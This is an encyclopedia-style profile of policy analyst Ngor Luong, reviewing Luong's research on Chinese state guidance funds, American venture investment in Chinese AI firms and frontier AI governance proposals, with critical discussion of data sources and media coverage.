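# Ngor Luong: career and research on Chinese AI financing and US investment restrictions

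## Career, collaborators and range of work

Ngor Luong is a policy analyst who studies China's technology sector, especially its financing. Most of Luong's published research dates from several years at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Luong later worked at the State Department and at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on the security effects of economic ties with China. Much of Luong's work is about who funds Chinese artificial intelligence and what the United States should do about the share that comes from Americans.

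CSET writes mainly for government officials about AI and other technologies relevant to national security. Its staff includes policy analysts, data scientists, software engineers and a translation manager. That mix suits Luong's subject because the evidence comes partly from Chinese-language documents and partly from databases of investment deals.

Many of those deals are venture capital, which is money invested in young private companies in return for a share of ownership. The investor profits if the company is later sold or lists on a stock exchange, and loses the investment if it fails, so venture investors often also give the company advice, make introductions and lend it their reputation.

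Governments have long screened investment from abroad. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and the president can block a purchase that threatens national security. Because the business is on American soil, officials can question its owners or attach conditions to the sale. Outbound screening covers Americans who invest in companies abroad. A Chinese startup is mostly out of reach of US law, so the rule has to bind the American investor. Officials also have a different worry, that American money and know-how will help a Chinese company build something the Chinese military can use. Export controls restrict the sale of goods and technology, but they do not stop someone from buying shares.

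### Posts and dates

Luong earned a BA in international politics and economics at Middlebury College and then worked on Chinese industrial policy and 5G mobile networks at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. In the center's *There Is a Solution to the Huawei Challenge* (2020), Melanie Hart and Jordan Link thank Luong, then a China research intern, for research support. They list foreign sales by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei that Chinese state banks financed, with the lender, borrower and sum for each. In 2009, for example, the China Development Bank provided $1 billion for América Móvil in Mexico. It is unknown how much of the list is Luong's work, but the approach resembles that of Luong's later research, which starts by identifying who supplied the money.

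The date of Luong's move to CSET is not public. CSET's website shows "March 2020" beside Luong's profile, seven months before the Huawei report came out, but doesn't call it a start date. Luong was a senior research analyst by February 2024, when Luong testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) on Chinese investment in military AI. According to the USCC's witness biography, *Ngor Luong*, Luong was then working toward a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown, which Luong has since completed. While at CSET, Luong was also a nonresident fellow at the Global China Hub of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. The Atlantic Council's *Ngor Luong* page now lists Luong as a former fellow.

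Two biographies describe Luong's time at the State Department differently, and neither gives dates. According to CSET's *Ngor Luong* page, Luong was a CSET fellow at the department while still at CSET. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's staff biography, *Ngor Luong*, Luong left CSET and then served as a policy advisor in the department's Office of the Chief Economist, covering China's economy, trade and emerging technologies. These could be two jobs, but they may well be one. Federal agencies can borrow staff from universities, and at least one of Luong's CSET colleagues went to the Commerce Department that way, keeping a CSET fellowship while holding a government title.

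By September 2025, Luong had joined the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission as senior policy analyst on its economics and trade team. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China and to recommend legislation. Luong still held the post on March 23, 2026, when the commission published a paper by Luong. The commission's staff page no longer listed Luong on November 24, 2026, so Luong probably left between those two dates. No later post is publicly known.

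### Collaborators

Emily Weinstein worked on Chinese technology transfer and talent at CSET, first as a research analyst and then as a research fellow. Weinstein and Luong wrote the 2023 study of American investors in Chinese AI companies. They also commented on the Treasury Department's plans for outbound rules, with colleagues from the Atlantic Council and the Center for a New American Security, and wrote a blog post about the August 2023 executive order that led to those rules. According to CSET's *Emily S. Weinstein* page, Weinstein then held a fellowship at the Commerce Department as a senior advisor in the office that oversees export controls. By November 2026 Weinstein was the USCC's director for technology and innovation. Luong and Weinstein both went on to advise Congress at the commission, though it is unclear whether they overlapped there.

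Luong wrote the 2021 study of Chinese guidance funds, which are public-private investment funds meant to both earn returns and serve the state's industrial policy, with Zachary Arnold and Ben Murphy. Arnold was a research fellow at CSET and later led analysis at its Emerging Technology Observatory, which publishes data tools. He and Luong also wrote a shorter paper on China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body that brings together local governments, universities and companies. Murphy ran CSET's translation work, which was important to the guidance fund study because it relied exclusively on Chinese-language sources. In July 2026, CSET's *Our Team* page still listed Murphy as translation manager but no longer listed Arnold.

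### Work outside investment finance

Luong and Ryan Fedasiuk, then also at CSET, wrote a chapter for the 2022 Routledge book *Chinese Power and Artificial Intelligence*. The chapter covers Chinese state plans, research and funding for AI, so it is closely related to the guidance fund study.

In *Quad AI*, from the same year, Luong and several CSET colleagues measured joint AI research and investment among the members of the Quad, a diplomatic grouping of the United States, Australia, Japan and India. Australia, India and Japan each had close ties to both the United States and China but worked far less with one another, which is awkward for a grouping that wants to offer an alternative to Chinese technology.

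For *Assessing China's AI Workforce* (2023), Luong and colleagues used Chinese job advertisements from spring 2021 to see where employers wanted AI workers. More than three-quarters of the postings came from three regions: the Yangtze River Delta, the Pearl River Delta and the area around Beijing. The advertisements measure demand for workers rather than actual hiring.

*Which Ties Will Bind?* (February 2024) examines whether the American technology companies that helped keep Ukraine's government and army running would also help Taiwan in a conflict with China. Luong and two CSET colleagues, Sam Bresnick and Kathleen Curlee, looked at 18 companies that had supported Ukraine. CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Which Ties Will Bind?"* names eight with extensive economic links to China: Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Tesla. These links range from sales revenue to direct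 investment. They show what each company stands to lose, which is some evidence of how it would behave in a war but not a prediction. The three also wrote an opinion piece, *U.S. Big Tech in China*, on why most of the large firms kept investing there despite poor market and political conditions. CSET's *Executive Summary from "Big Tech in Taiwan"* describes a later study of an opposing incentive, namely what 17 of the companies that helped Ukraine have at stake in Taiwan.

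Luong also contributed to a CSET brief on competition in the American AI market. The brief tracks purchases of AI companies. Such deals had grown sharply over a decade, and the large technology companies were the most active buyers. The brief raises the concern that a few dominant firms could use their power in harmful ways and weaken the country's technological lead.

### AI Governance at the Frontier

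Luong's work furthest from finance is *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), written with three co-authors. Luong worked on it at CSET, but it came out in November 2025, after Luong had moved to the USCC. The paper offers lawmakers a way to examine the many competing plans for regulating frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. It identifies each plan's assumptions, the conditions that would have to hold for the plan to work, but does not rank the plans.

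They chose five American proposals from 2023 and 2024:

- OpenAI's account of its own approach to frontier risk
- "Zero Trust AI Governance", by the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups
- an academic paper on frontier regulation by 24 scholars
- California's bill SB-1047, which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024
- a framework by four US senators on extreme risks

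The method is to break a proposal into four components (why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how) and then check whether they fit together. Considering the "why" leads to the questions of which risks matter and who should have primary oversight. Comparing "who" with "how" raises the question of whether the people named in the plan can use the tools it gives them. Comparing the tools with the goals and the areas to be governed raises the question of whether the tools would achieve anything even if capable people used them.

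For example, SB-1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors, who would check compliance with the law and write a report for the developer to send to California's attorney general. The "who" is the third-party auditor and the "how" is the audit. Together, they show that the bill assumes there are enough independent auditors with the skill and access to examine a frontier AI system, which the bill cannot itself ensure. Four of the five proposals depend on this assumption. Narayanan and colleagues cite research suggesting that it holds only partly, because some auditors lack independence and some audit standards have a poorly defined scope.

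A legislator who has not chosen among the five plans can still work on audit standards and auditor training, since most of the plans would need them. The paper cautions that if several laws rely on the same auditors, they may not be able to cope.

The comparison also helps locate disagreement. OpenAI, SB-1047 and the senators' framework all assume that developers can prevent the theft or leak of a model, while the other two proposals do not address this. The omission could reflect a view that theft is not central to governing AI, or a view that it matters but nobody will solve it for a long time. These views are very different, and the second depends partly on a technical question that people can investigate.

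The authors find that the five proposals agree most on institutions and least on techniques. All five assume a need for risk management frameworks and information sharing. Only two or three rely on each of these techniques: watermarking (marking AI output so that people can identify it), tracing harms back to an AI system, and monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power. Only SB-1047 assumes that developers can shut a model down completely.

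The paper compares only five proposals and calls an assumption "shared" if two of them make it, so its counts are limited evidence of agreement. A blank in the comparison means that a proposal doesn't mention an assumption, not that it rejects it. Some of the agreement also comes from loose wording. The paper lists all five proposals as treating disclosures by AI companies as useful, but OpenAI did not specifically propose disclosing anything to the government. It proposed telling other labs about weaknesses in its models and publishing system cards, which explain how a system works. The Zero Trust groups wanted outside auditors to have full access to companies' data and model interfaces. OpenAI and these groups could both support "disclosure" and still disagree about every clause of a disclosure law.

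The proposals were also dated by the time the analysis appeared. OpenAI had disbanded one of the teams that its plan relied on, and California had passed a narrower law, SB-53. The authors reply that assumptions may outlast the details of any one plan, which seems right at least for auditing.

### Return to China's AI industry

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the USCC, returns to Chinese industry and describes two cycles that reinforce each other. Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model processes information, and charge little for use. In the digital loop, low prices attract users, wide use leads to improvements, and the improvements attract more users. In the physical loop, factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt the cheap models, and their operations generate industrial data used to improve the models.

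American export controls on advanced chips target the digital loop. Luong argues that they do little about the physical loop, because a factory can run an open model without the hardware needed to train a new model. The argument is strongest on adoption, where there are figures to support it. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Luong also forecasts that factory data could create a lasting lead, writing that such data "may compound into advantages".

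The paper also touches on the older question of who pays for AI. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together made at least $350 billion in AI capital expenditures in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. A footnote gives a much higher Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for China. Company spending also leaves out some Chinese state support. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, for instance, have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half.

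## What Chinese documents show about state-backed funds

Besides providing cheap electricity, Chinese governments support AI by investing in companies, often through guidance funds. By early 2020 officials had set up 1,741 of these funds, which had a combined fundraising target of 11 trillion Chinese renminbi (RMB), or $1.55 trillion, and had raised 4.76 trillion RMB ($672 billion). Policymakers and journalists abroad were following the funds closely, but there was little systematic research in English on whether they worked.

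*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) draws on hundreds of Chinese-language documents, including regulations, audit reports, newspaper articles, interviews and blogs. Most date from November 2014 to November 2020. An appendix gives long translated excerpts, so readers who don't know Chinese can check many of the claims. *Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) presents the same findings in ten pages.

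### Grading the documents

The study sorts its sources by how authoritative they are. Authoritative sources, such as the *People's Daily* and the National Audit Office, reflect the Chinese authorities' official position. Quasi-authoritative sources, such as state-sponsored newspapers and academic journals, interpret that position in line with the authorities' views. The study classes private research firms, consultants and independent media as non-authoritative.

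"Authoritative" here describes whose view a document expresses and has little to do with its accuracy. A party newspaper is good evidence of what leaders want, but it may give few details or leave out what went badly. A private data company may have better numbers despite having no official standing. The study's totals for the number and size of the funds come from Zero2IPO, a private research firm in the least authoritative group.

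Audit reports are unusual because they are official documents that criticize the government's own funds. They are probably the study's most convincing evidence, since auditors have little reason to invent failures that embarrass the state. But auditors look for problems, and the authors chose excerpts they considered representative rather than counting how many documents supported each point. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is.

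### How a guidance fund works

A central, provincial or local government agency creates a fund to promote an industry such as semiconductors, encourage an activity such as starting companies, or bring business to a particular place. As the fund's sponsor, the agency sets a target size and commits money from its budget, commonly 20 to 30 percent of the target.

The rest is supposed to come from other investors, whose contributions are called "social capital". Many of these investors are state-owned companies and state-run banks, so a fund can meet its social capital goal without attracting any private investors. Many Chinese commentators nevertheless use the term as if it meant private money.

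Most guidance funds are limited partnerships, the usual legal form for investment funds worldwide. The general partner chooses the investments and runs the fund day to day. The limited partners, including the social capital investors, put in money and share the profits or losses. The general partner may be a professional fund manager, a state-owned investment company, or a body that a government agency set up for the purpose. Officials and government-appointed expert committees often influence its decisions.

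Some funds directly buy shares in companies or pay for factories and industrial parks. Others put money into smaller "sub-funds", which choose the companies. Either way, the sponsor usually attaches conditions, such as requiring that the money go to businesses in its own province. To compensate other investors for these restrictions, the sponsor may give up some of its returns or agree to cover their losses.

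By early 2020, guidance funds had raised about 43 percent of their combined target (4.76 trillion of 11 trillion RMB), though many were still raising money. At that rate, a hypothetical fund with a 10 billion RMB target, whose sponsor promised 2 to 3 billion and sought the rest from outside investors, would raise about 4.3 billion. If the sponsor paid its full share, outside investors would have supplied only 1.3 to 2.3 billion, less than a third of what the plan required from them. Real funds vary widely, and some sponsors also failed to pay their own share. In 2018, one fund manager told a state newspaper that a contract to run a 10 billion RMB fund had collapsed because the local government could not afford it.

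### What officials hoped for

One of the three benefits Chinese officials expected from this design was market discipline. When a government hands out subsidies, officials choose who gets them, which invites waste and corruption. Managers and investors with their own money at stake should choose more carefully, and they bring contacts and business judgment that officials lack.

Officials also wanted patient capital, meaning money from investors who can wait years for a return. New technology companies often run short of cash after they have a working product but before they can make and sell it at scale, a stage investors call the "valley of death". The Beijing Science and Technology Innovation Fund, for example, has a planned life of 15 years.

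The other hope was that funds would make existing industrial policies work better together. A fund with good government connections can help a company get premises, subsidies and staff as well as money.

The director of the finance bureau in Weifang, a city in Shandong province, described one success. A local company, Shengrui Transmission, had developed an eight-speed automatic transmission but could not afford large-scale production. The city created a fund that bought shares for 13.2 million RMB and lent another 100 million RMB to the project. This is an official's account of the city's own work. Nearly 90 percent of the money was debt, so the arrangement differed considerably from the model of investors sharing a startup's risks.

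### Seven weaknesses

Luong and colleagues found that most funds fell short of these hopes, and identified seven problems:

- Funds often raise much less than planned.
- Much of the money they raise never reaches a project.
- There are too many funds, with overlapping goals.
- Many have poor managers.
- Some waste money on nonstrategic or illicit uses.
- They put too little into early-stage companies.
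- They often fail to attract private money, and sometimes crowd it out.

Several of these problems arose because local officials copied one another and announced funds for whichever industries the central government favored, whether or not their area had suitable companies. By mid-2019, cities and districts alone had nearly 1,300 funds. One research firm reported that many regions had set up AI funds despite having few local AI companies, and that some managers responded by backing projects that barely qualified. Other managers held on to the money. When the National Audit Office checked a sample of provincial venture capital guidance funds in 2018, one in six had never made an outside investment.

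The city of Dalian's guidance fund, which had raised 450 million RMB, did badly even after it found projects. An audit showed that 11 of the 15 projects its sub-fund backed failed to meet expectations, and eight of those were in court when the fund withdrew. The auditors also found that the city had not properly separated the fund's investors from its managers or tied management fees to performance. In Kaihua County, Zhejiang's provincial auditors found that a manager broke the rules by using about 91 million RMB from a government industry fund to buy company shares that already traded on an over-the-counter market.

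In 2018, a state financial news outlet reported that only about a quarter of guidance fund investments were in companies at the seed or startup stage. Officials who must protect state assets have good reason to prefer established businesses, because they may have to answer for each failure, while a venture investor can accept nine failures for one large success.

State-owned investors have a similar incentive. A former senior development official explained that they can say they were following government policy if they lose money in a guidance fund, but take the blame if they lose it with a private manager. They are therefore likely to keep investing in guidance funds despite poor returns, which undermines the idea that investors will discipline the managers. The evidence that guidance funds drive out private money is more limited. It includes a 2014 academic study that found the effect in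 provinces with mature venture capital markets but predates the boom in guidance funds.

### The verdict and how to track it

Despite these problems, Luong and colleagues concluded that the model is "no silver bullet, but it should not be casually dismissed". They argued that even a fund that wastes much of its capital may do better than the alternative, cash handouts to favored companies. Some funds were also improving. Many had hired professional managers, and some had relaxed rules on local investment. In 2019 Shenzhen published a list of 25 sub-funds that it had cut off.

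The full study calls guidance funds "very likely better" than China's older tools, while the short version calls them "probably better". "Probably" fits the evidence more closely. Much of the support comes from Chinese officials and investors explaining why they prefer funds to subsidies, and the study includes no comparison of what each approach achieved for the same money.

Luong and her coauthors proposed more than a dozen indicators for following the funds' progress. In fundraising, signs of progress would include a smaller gap between targets and money raised, and a larger share of investors without government ties. In investment, more capital would reach early-stage companies, and more funds would report returns above 1.5 times what they put in. In management, governments would close failing funds and let professionals make the decisions. The indicators are useful because most of them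 could improve or worsen, so later evidence can count for or against the model.

In the Atlantic Council's *Financing Mechanisms Underpinning China's Tech Self-Reliance* (2022), Luong examined guidance funds alongside direct state spending and private investment that the government tries to steer. Using Zero2IPO data, she found that guidance funds raised less than 75 percent of their target amount in every year from 2011 to 2021. She still saw partial success in semiconductors, where China's share of the global market rose from 3.8 percent in 2015 to 9 percent in 2020, although its industry remained generations behind that of the United States. It is hard to know how much guidance funds contributed to that rise, because chipmakers also attracted private money, and Chinese listed companies, many of them in strategic sectors including semiconductors, received $41 billion in direct subsidies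 in 2019 alone.

In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Luong (2024) reported that guidance fund fundraising fell 35 percent in 2022, a figure also calculated from Zero2IPO data. Luong connected the funds' difficulties to local government debt. The fall may not be entirely a bad sign, since Zero2IPO described 2022 as a year of consolidation and the 2021 study had identified an excess of funds as a problem.

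### What investment records add

In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (2023), Wei, Ang and Jia used investment records to study the same subject. Their article in *The China Quarterly* covers 1,849 funds that existed by 2021 and adds interviews with five people in Beijing. Only 26 percent of the funds had reached their target size, and only 34 percent had made at least one investment in a company or sub-fund.

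This supports the 2021 study's findings on fundraising and idle money, but it is not fully independent confirmation because the records come from Zero2IPO, which also supplied the earlier study's totals. The 26 percent is a different measure from the 43 percent in the example above. It is the share of funds that reached their full target, so a fund that raised 90 percent of its goal counts as having missed it.

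The two studies differ more on how many funds never invested. The share was about one in six in the 2018 audit and two in three in the Zero2IPO records. The audit covered only 36 funds in 11 provinces. The database covers far more, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss some investments, which could make active funds look idle. The true share is probably between the two.

They also read a 2016 national audit of 235 funds differently. Luong and colleagues translate the finding as "only 15% of funds in place actually raised social capital", which sounds as if 15 percent of the funds did so. Wei and colleagues take the 15 percent as the private share of the money raised. "In place" describes money more naturally than organizations, so the second reading seems likelier. The difference matters because, under the first reading, a fund with one small outside investor would count toward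 the 15 percent even if almost all its money came from the state.

The records mainly add evidence of regional differences. Of the funds that had made an investment, 52 percent were in eastern China, where there are more good companies and more experienced investors. An executive told Wei and colleagues that some coastal governments could mobilize up to 70 percent of a fund's target, while governments in other provinces might contribute no more than 10 percent. A national average therefore obscures the difference between fairly capable funds in rich provinces and many inactive ones elsewhere.

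Wei and colleagues also identify turnover among local leaders as a cause, which gets little attention in the 2021 study. In 2016 Guiyang, the capital of the poor inland province of Guizhou, helped set up a big data fund meant to attract 100 to 150 billion RMB. Chen Min'er, the provincial leader behind the big data strategy, was transferred the next year. By 2021 the records showed no investments by the fund. The province also lacked local businesses that needed data services, so the fund might have struggled even if Chen had stayed.

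The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, complicates the argument about market discipline. The fund finances China's chip industry. Luong and colleagues quote a Chinese commentator who uses it as an example of failure to attract private money, because no private capital took part in its first phase, but Wei and colleagues list it among the most successful funds. It raised 139 billion RMB against a target of 120 billion, and reportedly earned a 125 percent return between 2014 and 2019. The case shows that a fund can raise money and report high returns without private investors, though one exceptionally well-connected national fund does not prove that they are unnecessary.

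### State money in Chinese AI today

The state's role has grown since Luong's 2021 study. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, found that government venture investment has increased rapidly since 2014 and that its growth has gradually overtaken that of private venture capital. They attribute the shift to a reform of China's Budget Law. This fits Luong's study, which listed new limits on other kinds of local spending among the causes of the guidance fund boom.

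State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed in China's private equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). Those figures cover more than guidance funds. One sign of improvement in the 2021 study was more money from investors without government ties, but in the wider market private and foreign investors have pulled back.

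Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (2026) describes the central government's new funds aimed at AI. In January 2025, two ministries created a 60 billion RMB National AI Industry Investment Fund for early-stage companies. A 100 billion RMB national venture capital guidance fund, which invests through regional funds and then sub-funds, followed less than a year later. The Big Fund had already raised a third round of 344 billion RMB in 2024.

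Wang puts the capital committed to all guidance funds at 7.7 trillion RMB by the end of 2024. This figure is not directly comparable with the 4.76 trillion of 2020 because it counts money that investors have promised rather than paid in, and it includes funds for public infrastructure. Without those infrastructure funds, commitments came to 6.44 trillion RMB against a target of 10.39 trillion, or 62 percent. The different way of counting may account for some or all of the increase from 43 percent.

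Wang's account also gives reason to doubt that the capital is patient. The national funds may have horizons of 15 to 20 years, but the money passes through local officials, who change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. Private managers have short deadlines too. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals include a clause that makes the company buy back an investor's shares if it misses a target, such as going public by a set date. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. A company can therefore have to repay money from a 20-year fund within five years.

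Regions have also copied one another in AI. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, many of them nearly identical, and more than 150 companies later entered the market for humanoid robots. Many data centers built during the rush have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity.

Commercial investors still matter, at least for the most sought-after companies. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined the AI lab DeepSeek's October 2026 funding round. But Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) names the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the largest prospective investors. State and private money are hard to separate here too, since CATL is a private company that has received guidance fund investment.

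### Returns and innovation

Policy documents and audits can show how officials designed a fund and where it broke its own rules. They provide much less evidence of whether its investments made money or produced new technology. A failed project might be the result of corruption or a normal loss in a risky business. Official evaluations do not help much. Under rules from 2018, half of a fund's score while it is investing depends on policy goals, such as attracting outside money. Financial performance counts only when the fund winds up, and then for 20 percent of the score.

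In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), Beraja, Peng and colleagues compared AI companies backed by government funds with those backed by private funds. Government funds chose companies that looked weaker beforehand, as the 2021 study's criticism of fund managers might suggest, but those companies then grew faster than the privately backed ones. Private funds also tended to follow government investments rather than being crowded out by them.

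These results are the best reason to think the 2021 study may have been too critical of the funds, at least in AI, but companies that start small can grow quickly in percentage terms, and some might have grown anyway. According to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford research center's summary of the paper, 71 percent of AI companies with both government and private funding received the government money first. Private investors could have treated state backing as a good sign, or government funds could have reached promising companies a little earlier.

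Wang thinks an industry can succeed even when its investors earn poor returns. When too many companies compete, investors lose money, but prices fall and the technology spreads. Competition among Chinese language models cut the price of using them by more than 90 percent. Wang points to electric vehicles as a precedent: roughly 400 of 500 new Chinese ventures closed, and the survivors became strong exporters. AI companies have not yet reached that scale abroad, and the comparison shows little about what the same money could have achieved elsewhere. According to the Stanford summary, it remains unclear whether the gains in innovation justify the cost.

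## What deal records show about US money in Chinese AI

Along with state funds, American venture firms and the investment arms of American chipmakers have bought shares in Chinese AI companies. By early 2023, some people in Washington wanted the government to review such deals. In *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, Weinstein and Luong (2023) set out to measure the scale of this investment and identify the main investors.

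### How the study counted deals

The records came from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and their funding rounds, and covered 2015 to 2021. In a funding round, a company raises money for growth, often from several investors.

*Chinese AI Investment and Commercial Activity in Southeast Asia*, a related CSET study that Luong wrote with Margarita Konaev and Channing Lee, explains how CSET handles deal records. The researchers assign each investor and company to the country where it is headquartered. If Crunchbase doesn't list an investor's country, they look for it on company websites and in news reports, and if the value of a funding round is missing, they estimate it.

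"AI company" is a loose category. The Southeast Asian study includes a live-streaming platform and an online retailer whose software recommends products. If Weinstein and Luong used a similar definition, many of the Chinese companies they counted used AI in some other business, and their totals cover much more than spending on AI research.

The study came out on February 1, 2023, and CSET updated it on February 16, after the American chip company Qualcomm gave the authors new information. The correction notice doesn't specify what changed, but it may have concerned Qualcomm's own investments. The main totals stayed the same, since they already appear in the South China Morning Post's *US investors poured billions into Chinese AI firms*, a Reuters story from the day of release.

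### The American investors

Crunchbase recorded 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies over the period. The study identified 167 US investors, and at least one of them took part in 401 of the deals, or 17 percent. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, or 37 percent of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised.

| Deals | Number | Total raised | Average per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
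| With a US investor | 401 | $40.2 billion | about $100 million |
| Without a US investor | 1,898 | $69.8 billion | about $37 million |
| All | 2,299 | $110 billion | about $48 million |

In 92 percent of the deals without American investors, all the investors were Chinese, and these deals accounted for at least 71 percent of the money. Fox Business' *US weighs restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms* presents both percentages as shares of all deals, which is impossible because Americans took part in 17 percent of all deals. About 76 percent of all deals had only Chinese investors.

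Ninety-one percent of the American deals came at venture capital stages, such as the angel and seed rounds that fund a company's early work. GGV Capital, a venture firm, was the most active US investor, with 43 deals. Qualcomm Ventures took part in 13 and Intel Capital in 11, though the Qualcomm figure predates the correction.

Some American investors put money into the same businesses as companies that the US government had placed on a trade blacklist or would later add to it. GSR Ventures invested alongside the speech recognition company iFlytek after iFlytek was blacklisted. Silicon Valley Bank joined a deal with SenseTime, which makes facial recognition software, before SenseTime was blacklisted.

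According to 6do.world, a Chinese-language site that summarized the Reuters story, CSET found only one US-funded company that was developing AI for military or public safety use. That count probably understates the military relevance of the US-funded companies, because companies with mainly civilian products can also sell to the armed forces. Luong gives the example of 4Paradigm, which offers civilian AI products and won a Chinese military contract for decision-making software in 2020. In KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, a republished Nikkei Asia article, Luong compares AI to electricity because it has uses in so many industries.

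### Why $40.2 billion is not what Americans invested

Public records usually show who joined a round and how much the company raised, but not how much each investor paid. Suppose a Chinese company raises $500 million, including $20 million from a US fund. The study adds all $500 million to its total for deals with US investors, even though 96 percent of the money came from others. Americans would have supplied about $1.6 billion of the $40.2 billion total if every round had looked like this, and all of it if they had been the only investors. The Crunchbase data can't show the actual amount.

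Fox News noted that US investors took part in 17 percent of deals but that those deals brought in 37 percent of the funding, and concluded that American investments were "especially valuable". A simpler explanation is that large rounds tend to have more investors, so they are more likely to include an American one.

A few very large rounds probably make up much of the total. An average of $100 million is surprisingly high for a group of mostly venture deals. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), a note for the data company PitchBook, puts the median Chinese AI venture deal in 2020 at $4 million.

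The headquarters rule, on the other hand, undercounts American money. The China Project's *Chinese tech will lose more than money* points out that some venture firms based in China invest American money. CSET's rule counts their deals as Chinese. So $40.2 billion is roughly an upper limit on what US-based investors put into the recorded deals, but American money could also have reached Chinese companies by routes the study doesn't count.

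Directly after giving the figure, Weinstein and Luong wrote that they "do not know the exact portion" that came from US investors. Reuters included this caveat in its story, which one site ran under the headline *U.S. investors have plowed billions into China's AI sector, report shows*. The headline may well be true, since the possible range includes several billion dollars. The Nikkei Asia article omitted the caveat and reported that Americans had "funneled" more than $40 billion into Chinese AI companies.

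Supporters of investment restrictions used a similar number. *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), a summary of an opinion piece on the website of the Center for a New American Security, states that 243 US investors "funded 474 Chinese AI companies with $40.29 billion" between 2015 and 2023. It counts 760 deals, so the figure may come from a separate search, despite the nearly identical dollar total. The summary does not mention that other investors may have supplied part of the money.

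### Advice, contacts and reputation

Weinstein and Luong were at least as interested in the advice, contacts and reputation that American investors brought, which they call "intangible benefits". These benefits matter most to a young company with no track record, because other investors may treat a famous firm's backing as evidence of quality.

In her 2024 testimony, Luong gave the example of Easy Tech, a Chinese AI chip company. Intel Capital, a US firm, made a modest investment in the company, and Zhuhai S&T, a state-backed Chinese venture firm, then invested as well. Luong attributed the second investment partly to the higher profile that Intel Capital's backing gave Easy Tech.

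Investors can also pass on technical knowledge. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, told The China Project that American venture firms sometimes hire advisers from companies like OpenAI and DeepMind. Over several conversations, an adviser could steer a startup toward a particular approach to a problem without handing over secret documents. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) later looked for this kind of help in the records of five US venture firms.

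Weinstein accepts the usual reply that Chinese companies would find the money anyway. She told Nikkei Asia that they "are going to find the money regardless" of American investors, and that being able to say Intel backed them matters more. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the other benefits of American investment are as easy to replace.

Some investors think Chinese startups can get the help American investors offer from other sources. Gary Rieschel, founding managing partner of the Shanghai venture firm Qiming, told The China Project that when the firm started investing in China in 2006, even one experienced chief executive was hard to find, but that by 2023 most startups could recruit a complete team. Another investor, who had long experience in China but did not want to be named, called Silicon Valley's unique value a myth and saw little difference between capable investors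 from China, Singapore, Germany or Israel. People who invest in China have a commercial reason to play down the effect of US restrictions. Still, Rieschel's point is plausible and suggests that American coaching was worth more at the start of the study period than it is now.

The Easy Tech case is inconclusive because Intel Capital may have picked a company that the Zhuhai firm would have backed anyway. A state fund's backing may also serve as a recommendation, as an American firm's could, since Beraja and colleagues found that private funds in China tended to follow government investments.

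Better evidence would come from comparing pairs of companies that had similar founders, products and sales before they raised money. One company in each pair would have an American investor, and the other an equally large investment from a Chinese firm. If the intangible benefits matter, the American-backed companies should raise their next round sooner or on better terms, and perhaps hire more experienced people. If both groups do equally well, the benefits are probably easy to replace. The test's weakness is that American investors may have noticed strengths that don't appear in the data.

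US investment restrictions offer a way around that problem, because they keep Americans out of certain fields regardless of a company's merits. Researchers could compare startups in those fields with similar startups in unrestricted fields, before and after the rules took effect. Deal records contain the names and dates this would require. Finding out why one group did better would also require interviews or company records, since Crunchbase doesn't track advice or introductions.

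### Chinese investors in Southeast Asia

Luong, Konaev and Lee used Crunchbase to study Chinese investment in Southeast Asian AI companies. They found that these companies received $7.3 billion from all investors in 658 deals between 2010 and 2021. Singapore received 94 percent of the money. US investors took part in about a third of the deals and Chinese investors in 12 percent.

The order was reversed by value, with deals involving Chinese investors worth about $3.5 billion and those involving US investors about $3.1 billion. Both totals include just over $1 billion in joint deals. But the US total would be larger without the streaming company JOYY's $1.45 billion purchase of Singapore's BIGO Technology in 2019, which counts toward the Chinese total.

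The study warns that these figures are the full value of each deal, yet it also concludes that Chinese investors "have put down more capital". This is close to Nikkei Asia's mistake with the $40.2 billion. In the BIGO purchase, however, JOYY was the buyer, so the whole sum can fairly count as Chinese.

The paper also lists 128 other links between Chinese technology companies and the region, such as new offices, data centers and sales of surveillance equipment. Thailand had 25 of these links but no recorded Chinese investment in its AI companies, so from deal records alone, Chinese companies would seem to have no part in Thai AI.

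### Foreign money since 2021

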